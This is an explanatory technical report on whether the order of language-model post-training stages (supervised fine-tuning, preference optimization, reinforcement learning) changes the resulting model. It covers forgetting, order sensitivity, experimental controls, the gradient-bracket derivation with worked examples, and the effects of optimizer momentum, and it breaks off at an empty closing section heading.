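# Order dependence of sequential training interventions in language model post-training

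## What are the stages of post-training, and what would show that their order matters?

Post-training is all of a language model's training after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in general text. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Developers add these behaviours in stages, each with its own data and objective, and each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced. A recipe is a choice of stages, their settings and their order.

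Two openly documented recipes, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, use the same sequence: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then direct preference optimization on pairs of better and worse responses, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). The OLMo 3 technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), has a section on each stage. The stages differ greatly in size. For the reasoning version of the 7B OLMo 3 model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) counts about 2.3 million examples in supervised fine-tuning and about 200,000 preference pairs. Other OLMo 3 models took different routes. The instruction-following version starts from the reasoning version's supervised checkpoint and trains on about 2.2 million additional examples, and another group goes straight from the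 pretrained model to reinforcement learning.

Developers could also run the same stages in a different order. This could produce a different model, because later training can weaken, overwrite or sometimes strengthen the effects of earlier training.

### Weights, loss, gradient and checkpoint

Given any text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions, that determine those probabilities. A loss is a number that is lower when the model's outputs better fit the training stage's objective. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly.

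Training repeats one step many times. The program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient, and moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets that distance, and a learning-rate schedule changes the rate during the run, typically from a high value to nearly zero. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment.

A stage takes one checkpoint and produces another. The gradient depends on the current weights, so a stage that starts from a different checkpoint takes different steps even on identical data. *Commutator Memory* (2026) describes an order-specific component that remains in the weights when two updates are swapped with content and exposure held fixed. For small updates, the leading part of this component is called the bracket.

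### The kinds of stage

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given responses. For each token in a response, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that token, so the loss falls as the response becomes more likely. People or other models can write the responses. The reasoning examples for OLMo 3 came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

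Preference optimization uses comparisons, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or a model judged better. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to these comparisons so that it can score any response, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

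In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The scorer can be a reward model or a program that checks the answer. In the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 recipe, as reproduced in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), programs check whether math answers are correct and whether responses meet the constraints in the instructions. A response that does not end properly scores zero.

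These names describe methods, but other names describe purposes, and one run of SFT can have a name of each kind. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) sorts fine-tuning by its main intended purpose. Safety training is meant to make responses less harmful, toxic or biased. Capability fine-tuning is meant to improve performance on a task or skill, such as programming or answering medical questions. A developer may do the safety training before release and a customer may do the capability fine-tuning afterwards, so one common order arises without anyone choosing it.

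Unlearning tries to remove specified knowledge, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, while leaving the model's other abilities intact. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to lower the probability of the unwanted text. Gradient difference does the same but also trains on text the model should keep. Representation misdirection disturbs the model's internal activity on inputs related to the unwanted topic. Knowledge editing, a related technique, changes individual facts that a model states.

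Any of these stages can update all the weights or train only a small addition to them. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the most common way to train an addition. It freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices, then adds the product of each pair to the frozen weights. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this reduced the number of trained values by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of three. These savings help research on ordering, which needs many complete training runs.

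### The DPO loss and its reference model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual objective of reinforcement learning with a reward model, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and a frozen reference model. The divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. The optimal solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each response y to a prompt x by exp(r(x,y)/β), where r is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

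Solving that expression for the reward gives β times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the preference pairs alone, which DPO averages over the whole data set. For a single pair the loss ℓ is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

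The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one;
- $s(y)$ is the amount by which the log-probability of response y in the trained model exceeds that in the reference model;
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, assigns to response y;
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen reference model assigns to the same response;
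- β is a positive number that sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model;
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1;
- log is the natural logarithm.

When training begins from the reference model, $s(y_w)$ and $s(y_l)$ are both 0, so the loss is −log σ(0), about 0.69, for every pair. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of a preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the expression inside σ becomes 1 and the loss for that pair falls to about 0.31. The gradient also shrinks, because DPO gives most weight to pairs that the model, measured against the reference, still ranks wrongly.

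In the original method, the reference model is the SFT model. When several stages follow each other, developers usually reset the reference to the model at the start of each stage. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on two preference objectives in turn, did this to match common practice. The reinforcement-learning stages in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* likewise compute their penalty against a frozen copy of the stage's starting model.

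Because of the reset, swapping two stages changes their losses as well as the weights from which each starts. The second stage's penalty holds the model near the result of the first, whichever stage that is. Neither penalty limits the model's total distance from where it was before both stages.

### Forgetting and order sensitivity

Forgetting is a loss of earlier gains during later training. For a stage A, a later stage B and accuracy on A's task,

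$$\text{Forgetting}_A = \text{Acc}_A(\text{after } A) - \text{Acc}_A(\text{after } A \text{ then } B).$$

Persistence makes the same comparison, but as the fraction of A's gain that remains after B. Both quantities require training in only one order, with one measurement after A and another after B.

An order effect needs two final models. Order sensitivity, a measure that comes from Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, is the absolute difference between them on one chosen measure M:

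$$\text{Order sensitivity}_M = \left|M(A \text{ then } B) - M(B \text{ then } A)\right|.$$

The absolute value doesn't show which order scored higher, so a useful report also includes the sign. It should cover more than one measure, since an order that improves performance on A's task may reduce performance on B's.

Forgetting by itself does not establish an order effect. An experiment that runs only "A then B" can show that B reduced A's gains, but not what would have happened with B first. B might then have done equal damage by leaving the model in a state where training on A helps less. Two invented cases illustrate the difference between forgetting and an order effect. In both, the starting model scores 50% on task A, and all figures are accuracies on task A.

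| Case 1: large forgetting, small order effect | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | 80% | 60% |
| B then A | 48% | 61% |

Forgetting in case 1 is 80 − 60 = 20 points, and only a third of A's gain persists. The bottom row shows that putting A last would gain only one point, though a researcher who ran only the order in the top row might recommend it. The two tasks may compete, so that both orders end in nearly the same trade-off between them.

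| Case 2: small forgetting, large order effect | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | 70% | 69% |
| B then A | 52% | 88% |

In case 2, forgetting is 1 point, and 95% of A's gain persists. Nothing in the top row suggests changing the order, but the reverse order scores 19 points higher. This could happen if, for example, stage B teaches the model to write out its reasoning, which does little for task A directly but lets the model learn much more from A's examples.

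A line of algebra connects the two quantities. Adding and subtracting the accuracy after A alone gives

$$\text{Acc}_A(B \text{ then } A) - \text{Acc}_A(A \text{ then } B) = \text{Forgetting}_A + \left[\text{Acc}_A(B \text{ then } A) - \text{Acc}_A(\text{after } A)\right].$$

The term in square brackets is how much running B first changes the result of A. It is −19 points in case 1, where it nearly cancels the forgetting, and +18 points in case 2, where it accounts for almost all of the effect. Experiments that run only one order do not measure this term.

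### Comparing two orders fairly

A clean experiment trains a model in both orders from the same checkpoint, with the same data, the same exposure (the number of times the model trains on each example) and the same settings. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) comes close to this ideal. For each of several pairs of tasks, it compares two runs that have the same examples, number of steps and random seed, and differ only in the order of the two blocks of data. A further run shuffles the same examples together, which shows whether either sequence improves on joint training.

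For one pair of tasks, order changed the target-task score by 9.55 percentage points, and training on the more useful task last beat the shuffled run by 7.75 points with the same compute. A proposed rule predicted order effects from a map of how much training on one task helps or hurts another. It set the order effect at half the difference between the two tasks' benefits, but for five pairs the measured interval excluded the predicted value. What each task contributes therefore did not, in general, predict the effect of their order. These experiments reordered blocks of instruction data within one kind of training, and swapping SFT with DPO or reinforcement learning leaves more room for unintended differences.

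#### Seed noise

Two training runs with the same recipe but different random seeds produce different models, because the seed determines the order of the examples, the starting values of LoRA matrices and, in reinforcement learning, the sampled responses. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats reruns with new seeds as the control condition for any comparison of recipes, since they show how much results vary when the recipe stays the same. In that project, the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report in their error bars.

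Safety measures can be especially noisy. The most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) was a small Llama model whose harmfulness score after fine-tuning was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, with the same data and settings. An experimenter who ran each order only once could easily mistake a gap of that size for an order effect.

Repeating each order more times reduces the uncertainty in the measured effect. If the scores of single runs have standard deviation s, the difference between the averages of n independent runs in each order has a standard error of s√(2/n). *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five post-training paths on three models with three seeds each, and found typical standard deviations between 0.012 and 0.076 on a score of political agreement. With three runs per order, the standard error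 of an order effect would range from about 0.01 to 0.06. An effect of 0.05 would be clear at the low end of that range but hard to distinguish from random variation at the high end.

*A helps B while B hurts A* also used three seeds per order and could detect effects of about 1.97 points or more. It labels an interval that includes zero "unresolved" rather than evidence that order has no effect, which is right for a small experiment.

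#### Learning-rate schedules

The same two data sets can produce different order effects under different learning-rate schedules. If a single decaying schedule runs across both, the last data set gets the smallest updates. If the schedule restarts for each stage, the second stage begins with large steps again and can overwrite more of the first. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, the order effect was 9.55 points with a decaying learning rate and 15.12 points with a constant one, so the decay had reduced the advantage of the most recent data. When whole stages are compared, each stage should keep its own schedule in both positions. Otherwise, a learning rate tuned for a stage in its usual position will favour the usual order.

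#### Unequal data

Two orders can unintentionally differ in how much training they include. Many developers stop a stage when its score on held-out data stops improving, which may happen sooner when the stage runs second.

For some stages, equal data is hard to define. SFT uses a fixed set of responses, but reinforcement learning trains on responses that the current model generates, so the same prompts lead to different training text in each order. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives this as a reason why post-training updates do not commute, because an earlier stage changes the data and supervision that the next stage uses. An experimenter should keep this difference, since it is part of the order effect, but should still match the prompts, the number of samples and the scorer.

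DPO raises a related problem because, in the procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the response pairs ideally come from the SFT model that DPO will then train. A developer who moves DPO ahead of SFT but keeps the old pairs therefore changes both the position of the stage and how well the pairs fit the model.

#### A shifting reference model

Researchers often report the results of preference training as a reward margin, which is β times the amount by which the trained model's preference for the better response exceeds the reference model's. If the current model becomes the new reference at each stage, the margin is zero at the start of stage 2, even if the model learned a strong preference in stage 1 and has forgotten none of it. Margins from the training logs of two orders are therefore not comparable. Bhandari and colleagues let the reference change during training but evaluated every checkpoint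 against the original model, which puts all the checkpoints on one scale.

### Averages that hide individual changes

An average score can stay level while a model loses some correct answers and gains others. To account for this, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, recorded whether models answered each question correctly before and after post-training. They compared nearly 30 post-trained models with their starting checkpoints on about 100 sub-benchmarks, using at least three seeds. They measure forgetting as the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and they call the share that went from wrong to right backward transfer.

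Guessing produces such transitions too. Two models that guess independently on questions with two options will show 25% right-to-wrong transitions with no change of knowledge. The method therefore assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, and that guesses before and after training are independent. With average accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, the expected share of right-to-wrong transitions from guessing is

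$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1 - a_{\text{post}}).$$

The correction multiplies the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers after it. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, the correction is (0.20/3) × 0.30, or 2 percentage points. The researchers subtracted this from the observed share of right-to-wrong transitions and set any negative result to zero. They applied a matching correction to the wrong-to-right transitions.

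The table gives their corrected totals for four models, as percentages of questions. The net change is the difference between the previous two columns.

| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 | +2.8 |
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | 1.3 | 1.4 | +0.1 |
| OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 | −24.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and INTELLECT-2 have similar figures in the last column, but instruction tuning changed the outcome on more than a fifth of the questions for the Llama model, while further reinforcement learning hardly changed INTELLECT-2. The Llama model lost 25.3% and gained 3.9% on questions about culture, and lost 7.3% and gained 19.3% on mathematics. OpenMath2, which was trained narrowly on mathematics, lost heavily in almost every area. Across the reasoning models, forgetting was greater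 with narrow training data than with mixed data, but it did not differ systematically between SFT and reinforcement learning.

Some apparent forgetting is a change of format. Pretrained coding models seemed to lose much of their knowledge when Harmon and colleagues questioned them in a chat format, but much less when the prompt contained worked examples. Some models computed the right answer inside code, where the automatic grading missed it. Comparisons of training orders can mislead in the same way, because the last stage tends to determine the format of the answers. If one order ends with a stage that teaches a different format, the model's measured accuracy can drop while its knowledge stays the same.

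The study compared each model only with its own starting checkpoint, so its figures measure forgetting and cannot show an order effect. The same question-by-question method could easily be used to compare two orders. Suppose that "A then B" and "B then A" both score 70%, but only the first is right on 12% of the questions and only the second is right on another 12%. Order sensitivity measured by average accuracy is zero, although the two models differ on 24% of the test. Some of that disagreement may be seed noise, because two runs of the same order with different seeds will also disagree on some questions. Only the disagreement above that rate counts as an effect of order.

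## Why does swapping two training stages give a different model?

The first stage changes the weights the second stage starts from, and therefore the steps the second stage takes. For two very small stages, a short calculation gives the difference in final weights between the two orders and shows which properties of the two losses make that difference large, small or zero.

### The difference between two small steps

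The gradient contains the slope of the loss for each weight, and the Hessian is a square table of how those slopes change as the weights move. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which slope i changes as weight j increases. For a model with a single weight, the gradient is the slope of the loss curve and the Hessian is its curvature. Multiplying the Hessian by a small change in the weights approximates the resulting change in the gradient.

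Suppose that a model starts at weights $\theta_0$, where the two losses have gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ and Hessians $H_A$ and $H_B$. One step of plain gradient descent on A, with learning rate η, moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$. This movement changes B's gradient from $g_B$ to approximately $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. A step on B then gives

$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta_0 - \eta g_A - \eta\,(g_B - \eta H_B g_A) = \theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A.$$

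The same reasoning for the reverse order gives

$$\theta_{BA} \approx \theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_A g_B.$$

Both orders share the term $-\eta(g_A + g_B)$, so it cancels when one result is subtracted from the other:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B).$$

The expression in parentheses is a Lie bracket, or bracket for short. The term $H_B g_A$ describes how A's step changes B's gradient, and $H_A g_B$ describes how B's step changes A's. The two orders give different weights when these effects are unequal.

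*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves this result and bounds its error. The omitted terms have length at most $\tfrac{1}{2}M\eta^3(\|g_A\|^2 + \|g_B\|^2)$, where $M$ is the fastest rate at which either Hessian can change per unit of distance and double bars denote vector length. Halving the learning rate cuts the leading difference to a quarter and the error bound to an eighth, so the formula becomes more accurate as the steps get smaller.

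### A worked example with one weight

Let the model have one weight θ, starting at 0, and let the losses be

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2, \qquad L_B = (\theta + 1)^2.$$

Loss A is lowest at θ = 1 and loss B at θ = −1, so the tasks conflict. The gradients are θ − 1 and 2(θ + 1), which equal −1 and 2 at the start. The curvatures are 1 and 2 everywhere. With η = 0.1, the steps are:

- A then B: the weight moves from 0 to 0.1, where B's gradient is 2.2, and then to 0.1 − 0.22 = −0.12.
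- B then A: the weight moves from 0 to −0.2, where A's gradient is −1.2, and then to −0.2 + 0.12 = −0.08.

The gap between the two results is −0.12 − (−0.08) = −0.04. The formula gives the same value, 0.01 × (2 × (−1) − 1 × 2) = −0.04, and is exact here because the curvatures are constant. Each loss also ends lower when its own step comes last. A's loss is 0.627 if A goes first and 0.583 if last, and B's is 0.846 if B goes first and 0.774 if last.

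The results differ when the stages are longer. The table shows the final weight after k steps on each loss, still with η = 0.1. The last column applies the formula as if the k steps were one step k times as long.

| Steps per stage (k) | A then B | B then A | True gap | Scaled formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.120 | −0.080 | −0.040 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.349 | −0.085 | −0.264 | −0.36 |
| 10 | −0.823 | 0.340 | −1.163 | −4 |
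| 50 | −1.000 | 0.990 | −1.990 | −100 |

With ten steps per stage, the endpoints are about −0.82 and 0.34, so each order ends closer to the minimum of its last stage than to the other minimum. The formula still gives the right sign for the gap, but its value is more than three times too large. With k steps per stage, the true gap is −2(1 − 0.9^k)(1 − 0.8^k). As k grows, this levels off at −2, the distance between the two minima, because the last stage removes nearly all trace of the one before it.

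Unlike this one-weight model, a real model has billions of weights, and many settings of them may suit both tasks. It therefore does not have to get worse at one task to learn the other.

### When order does not matter

In the simplest case, the two losses depend on separate weights, $L_A$ only on $\theta_1$ and $L_B$ only on $\theta_2$. A step on either loss then leaves the other's gradient unchanged, so both products in the bracket are zero. Plain gradient descent reaches the same point in either order after any number of steps.

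Two stages can change each other's gradients even when they train different weights, so their order can still matter. If stage A updates only the early layers of a network and stage B only the late ones, B's loss still depends on the early layers, because their output feeds into the late ones.

Order can also stop mattering when the two losses share a minimum. If loss B in the worked example had its minimum at θ = 1, its starting gradient would be −2 and the bracket would be 2 × (−1) − 1 × (−2) = 0. With several weights, two quadratic losses must share a minimum and also have Hessians that commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result. Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025) derive the general version of this case in *Commute Your Domains* and show that if training on any two data sets commutes everywhere, the final weights depend only on the amount of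 each data set and not on its schedule.

Training order can matter even when the two stages' gradients are orthogonal. Suppose stage A has loss $L_A = \theta_1$, stage B has loss $L_B = \theta_2 + c\,\theta_1\theta_2$, and both weights start at zero. A's gradient initially points along $\theta_1$ and B's along $\theta_2$, but a step on A changes B's gradient. If each stage takes one gradient step of size $\eta$, the final values of $\theta_2$ under the two orders differ by $c\eta^2$. The near-orthogonal gradients that researchers have found in sequential DPO therefore do not rule out an order effect.

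Two orders can also give different weights but the same score. To a first approximation, a test loss changes only when the weights move along its gradient. If the bracket is perpendicular to that gradient, swapping the stages barely changes the loss on that test, though it may change the loss on another test a lot.

### Curvature and forgetting

Curvature also determines how much of an earlier stage's gain a later stage destroys. Suppose that stage A has brought the weights close to a minimum of its loss, where the gradient is nearly zero, and that stage B then moves them by Δθ. The rise in A's loss is approximately

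$$L_A(\theta + \Delta\theta) - L_A(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H_A\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of A's loss in any direction. Twice the movement in the same direction causes four times the rise.

The direction in which a later stage moves the weights can matter more than the distance. If A's loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, moving the weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the sharp direction and by 0.00005 in the flat one. The bound on the right assumes the worst direction, so a later stage may move the weights a long way and still raise A's loss only slightly.

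If stage A stopped early, its gradient $g_A$ is not zero, and the estimate needs the additional term $g_A \cdot \Delta\theta$. This term is negative when stage B moves the weights in a direction that also lowers A's loss, so B can improve performance on A's task at first, until the curvature term becomes larger.

This forgetting calculation also has a consequence for order. If both stages in the worked example run until they converge, A then B ends at −1 with a loss of 2 on A, while B then A ends at 1 with a loss of 4 on B. The second stage moves the weight by the same distance in each order, but B's loss has twice the curvature, so training on B first causes twice as much forgetting. In a real pipeline the distances would also differ, since a stage with more steps or a higher learning rate usually moves the weights further. Curvature and distance both matter for protecting an early stage,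 and researchers have therefore measured the curvature of safety tasks.

Both mechanisms involve the product $H_A g_B$. It appears in the bracket and also in the rise in A's loss when a model that has converged on A takes a small step on B. With $\Delta\theta = -\eta g_B$, that rise is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_B \cdot (H_A g_B)$.

### Using the bracket to predict the better order

A developer usually cares about some test loss $L_E$ more than about the weights themselves. Multiplying the weight difference by the gradient $g_E$ of that loss gives

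$$L_E(\theta_{AB}) - L_E(\theta_{BA}) \approx \eta^2\, g_E \cdot (H_B g_A - H_A g_B).$$

A negative score means A then B should give the lower test loss. Rukhovich and colleagues introduced the score to test whether a training schedule is locally optimal, meaning no tiny rearrangement of its data would improve the target loss. According to their analysis, when there are two data sets and the score is nonzero, training on one at a time is better than mixing them, but this holds only for very small changes to the schedule.

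The data a model trains on last do not always have the advantage. In an example with two losses, Rukhovich and colleagues found regions of the weight space where a single reordering lowers both losses.

One test of the score used a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch on English and Russian. The baseline used equal shares of the two languages. From each of four checkpoints, alternative runs used more of one language for 4,000 steps, then more of the other for the next 4,000, with the same total amount of each. The language with the larger share at the end generally finished with a lower loss than in the baseline, and the other language with a higher one. These differences ranged from about 0.004 to 0.035, on losses of roughly 3.

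The score had the right direction at three of the four checkpoints, but its size was unreliable. This is weak support, because the measured direction was the same at all four, and simply predicting that the most recently trained language would benefit would have done at least as well. The researchers suggest that the mismatch comes from the Adam optimizer, noise in the gradients, and the length of the runs, since 8,000 steps are far from an infinitesimal change.

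Sweeney turned the score into a practical predictor and tested it on much shorter runs. The Hessian of a language model with a billion weights has a billion billion entries, too many to write out. The predictor uses only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which takes about twice as much computation as a gradient. It also evaluates $g_E$ at $\theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B)$, a point close to the endpoints of both orders. In the worked example, this improves the estimated order effect on A's loss from 0.040 to the exact value, 0.044.

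The main experiments used text from 17 sources, such as Wikipedia, legal opinions and computer code. Each trial trained the model on two sources in both orders, tested the results on a third, and checked whether the predictor had picked the better order. Sweeney computed the prediction once, from the starting model, and compared it with runs of increasing length. The table gives the share of correct predictions in 1,020 trials on Llama-3.2-1B, where random guessing would score 50%.

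| Steps on each data set | Plain gradient descent | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | not reported |
| 5 | 94.3% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 89.4% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 81.5% | 57.1% |
| 50 | 65.3% | 46.7% |

For plain gradient descent, the prediction picks the better order more often than chance, but it becomes less accurate as the runs get longer. A rule that takes less compute and compares only the directions of the gradients reached 77.5% accuracy at one step on a subset of these trials, so curvature adds some useful information. For AdamW, which is commonly used to train language models, the same prediction is close to chance.

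Results for post-training data follow the same pattern. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the predictor was right in 98.1% of trials with one step of SFT on each of two task categories and in 73.1% with 20 steps. For DPO on preference pairs from different sources, the figures were 98.9% and 72.2%. These trials swapped two data sets within one method, so they don't test swapping SFT with DPO.

Most of the language-model experiments trained only two groups of weights in the final layer, about 1–2% of the model. Training the corresponding weights in the last eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B gave 80.9% at one step. The order effects were small. With a learning rate of 0.001, test loss on Llama-3.2-1B differed between the two orders by an average of about 0.0003, far less than most developers would notice.

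Where the prediction works, it is faster than training in both orders. On Llama-3.2-1B with 20 steps per data set, it took 0.8 seconds instead of 10.8. Combining pairwise scores can also order more than two data sets. With three data sets, this found the best of the six possible orders in 87.5% of trials.

### Optimizers that average past gradients

AdamW keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and uses both to set the next step, so each gradient affects more than one step. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, argues that such averages make the effect of reordering larger, proportional to η rather than η².

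Momentum, a simpler method that keeps only the average of the gradients, shows why. At each step it updates

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + (1-\beta)\,g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta m,$$

with β typically around 0.9. A gradient continues to move the weights for as long as it remains in the average m. Over a window of K steps, the gradient at position r contributes with total weight $1 - \beta^{K-r+1}$. For two steps and β = 0.9, the weights are 0.19 for the earlier gradient and 0.10 for the later one. Swapping A and B then changes the result by about $0.09\,\eta\,(g_B - g_A)$, even if neither loss has any curvature.

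In the worked example, with m starting at zero, A then B ends at −0.0012 and B then A ends at −0.0278. The gap is +0.0266, of which the averaging contributes +0.0270 and the bracket only −0.0004. The gap has the opposite sign under plain gradient descent. Here the earlier gradient has had more time to act, so A then B ends closer to A's minimum.

Sweeney tested the claim by repeating short LoRA fine-tuning runs at different learning rates. If the order effect is proportional to a power of the learning rate, the slope of a log-log plot of the two gives that power. On the 1B Pythia model, the slope was 1.988 for plain gradient descent and 0.998 with momentum, close to the theoretical values of 2 and 1. With AdamW, the slope was also near 1 on two models.

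Shuffling the training data can change the result of a close comparison. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 AdamW steps on two different mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 random shuffles of each. At the lowest learning rate, a comparison based on one shuffle per mixture had a different sign from the average comparison in 16.5% of cases. At the highest rate, it did so in 43.7%. Shuffling is one source of the seed noise that any comparison of stage orders has to overcome.

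The effect builds up differently over a long run depending on how the data is arranged. According to Sweeney's analysis, the contributions of N independently shuffled windows partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of N. If A comes before B in every window, the contributions can add up in proportion to N. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) also distinguishes random shuffling, which produces cancellation, from structured orders, whose effects can accumulate.

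Neither case quite describes two long consecutive stages. With β = 0.9, a gradient 50 steps before the end already has a weight above 0.99, so momentum underweights only the last few dozen steps. Many developers also start each stage with a fresh optimizer. Each stage's leading contribution is then the same in either position, so, as in the two-step calculation, the contributions cancel when the two orders are compared. Sweeney cites an experiment by Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) in which order sensitivity collapsed when the optimizer's state was reset. The larger effect therefore matters mainly for the order of examples within a run, or for stages that carry the optimizer's averages from one to the next.

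### Traces of order in weights and activations

If the bracket describes what happens in a language model, the weights should contain evidence of the training order. *Commutator Memory*, another sole-author preprint by Sweeney (September 2026), looks for this evidence in four models with 1 to 8 billion weights: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qwen-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training data came from six kinds of text, including code, news and legal documents. Sweeney chose learning rates from 0.00064 to 0.0019 so that the small-step formula would hold.

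In the identification test, each model took one step on each of two sources, A and B, in both orders. Sweeney then multiplied the difference between the two final models by the bracket calculated from the starting model. A positive result indicates that the first of the two final models was trained on A then B. The test identified the order correctly in 66 of 72 cases (92%), including all 36 cases for the two larger models and 30 of 36 for the two smaller ones.

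The test requires the starting model, data from both sources, and both final models, which makes it easier than it may sound. With only one final model, accuracy was 78% on Qwen-3-4B and no better than chance on the other models, because a term common to both orders hid the difference.

In a second experiment, Sweeney examined which words account for the order effect by dividing the predicted difference in test loss among the tokens in the vocabulary. A few tokens accounted for most of it. For code and legal text, nine of the top 20 were digits. Sweeney then trained Qwen-3-4B again in both orders, with 90% less weight on the ten tokens that contributed most to the difference. This reduced the difference in test loss between the orders by a median of 32%. Reducing the weight on equally frequent tokens that contributed almost nothing to the difference reduced it by 0.2%.

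This intervention shows that the bracket can be used to locate part of an order effect before training in either order. It does not show that the model improved, because it measures the gap between the two orders, not the quality of either resulting model. In a separate test with DPO, Sweeney subtracted η² times the bracket from the model trained in one order, which closed a median 77% of the gap to the model trained in the other order. The correction used exactly the same batches as the training.

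The trace fades quickly when training continues. In 20 further runs on Qwen-3-4B, both final models were trained on the same batches from a third source. In the 18 runs that began with a trace in the expected direction, a median of 27% of it remained after four more steps, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. The main experiments used plain gradient descent with one to eight steps per source. The preprint makes no claim about scores on mathematics or programming benchmarks.

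In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) studied longer stages. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six data sets in turn, with five passes through each. The data sets contained similar questions about different famous people, whose names the researchers had replaced with random strings. After the last stage, they gave the model questions about people from each stage and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The average activations for the six groups of questions lay along a line in the order of training.

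A simple classifier could use these activations to distinguish people in the first stage from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people left out of the classifier's training data. When the researchers trained the model on one of the data sets again, that group moved to the most recent end of the line. The finding also held for Qwen2.5 models and for LoRA training of an 8B Llama model. In a control model trained on all the data mixed together from the start, the classifier's accuracy was 50%, the level expected by chance.

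This trace lasted much longer than the one in *Commutator Memory*. After 30 additional passes through all six data sets mixed together, the classifier still reached about 63%. The two results are compatible because *Commutator Memory* tracks the difference between two models along a single direction in their weights, while the classifier tests whether one model's activations differ between older and newer material. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that training history leaves a lasting trace, but they did not test whether swapping the stages would change how well the model answers questions.

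### From single steps to whole stages

The small-step theory explains why order dependence is normal in gradient training. The bracket is zero only under special conditions, and there is no reason to expect different post-training data sets to meet them. However, developers cannot use the theory to decide which of two full stages should come first. Its best predictor fell from 93% to 65% accuracy within 50 plain gradient steps per data set and was close to guessing with AdamW, while a post-training stage may have thousands of AdamW steps.

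The derivation also assumes that $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the same functions in both orders. DPO with a reset reference model and reinforcement learning on the model's own responses both break this assumption. Sweeney's corrections for a simplified reinforcement-learning objective worked when they used the same model outputs as the training, but not when they used different ones.

Long stages resemble the lower rows of the table in the worked example more than the top row. In the lower rows, the outcome depends on how far the last stage moves the weights, how sharply the earlier stage's loss rises along that path, and whether the tasks share good solutions. The bracket at the starting checkpoint does not determine any of these, so finding the direction and size of an order effect for stages of realistic length requires training models in both orders.

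## Should supervised tuning come before or after preference optimization and reinforcement learning?

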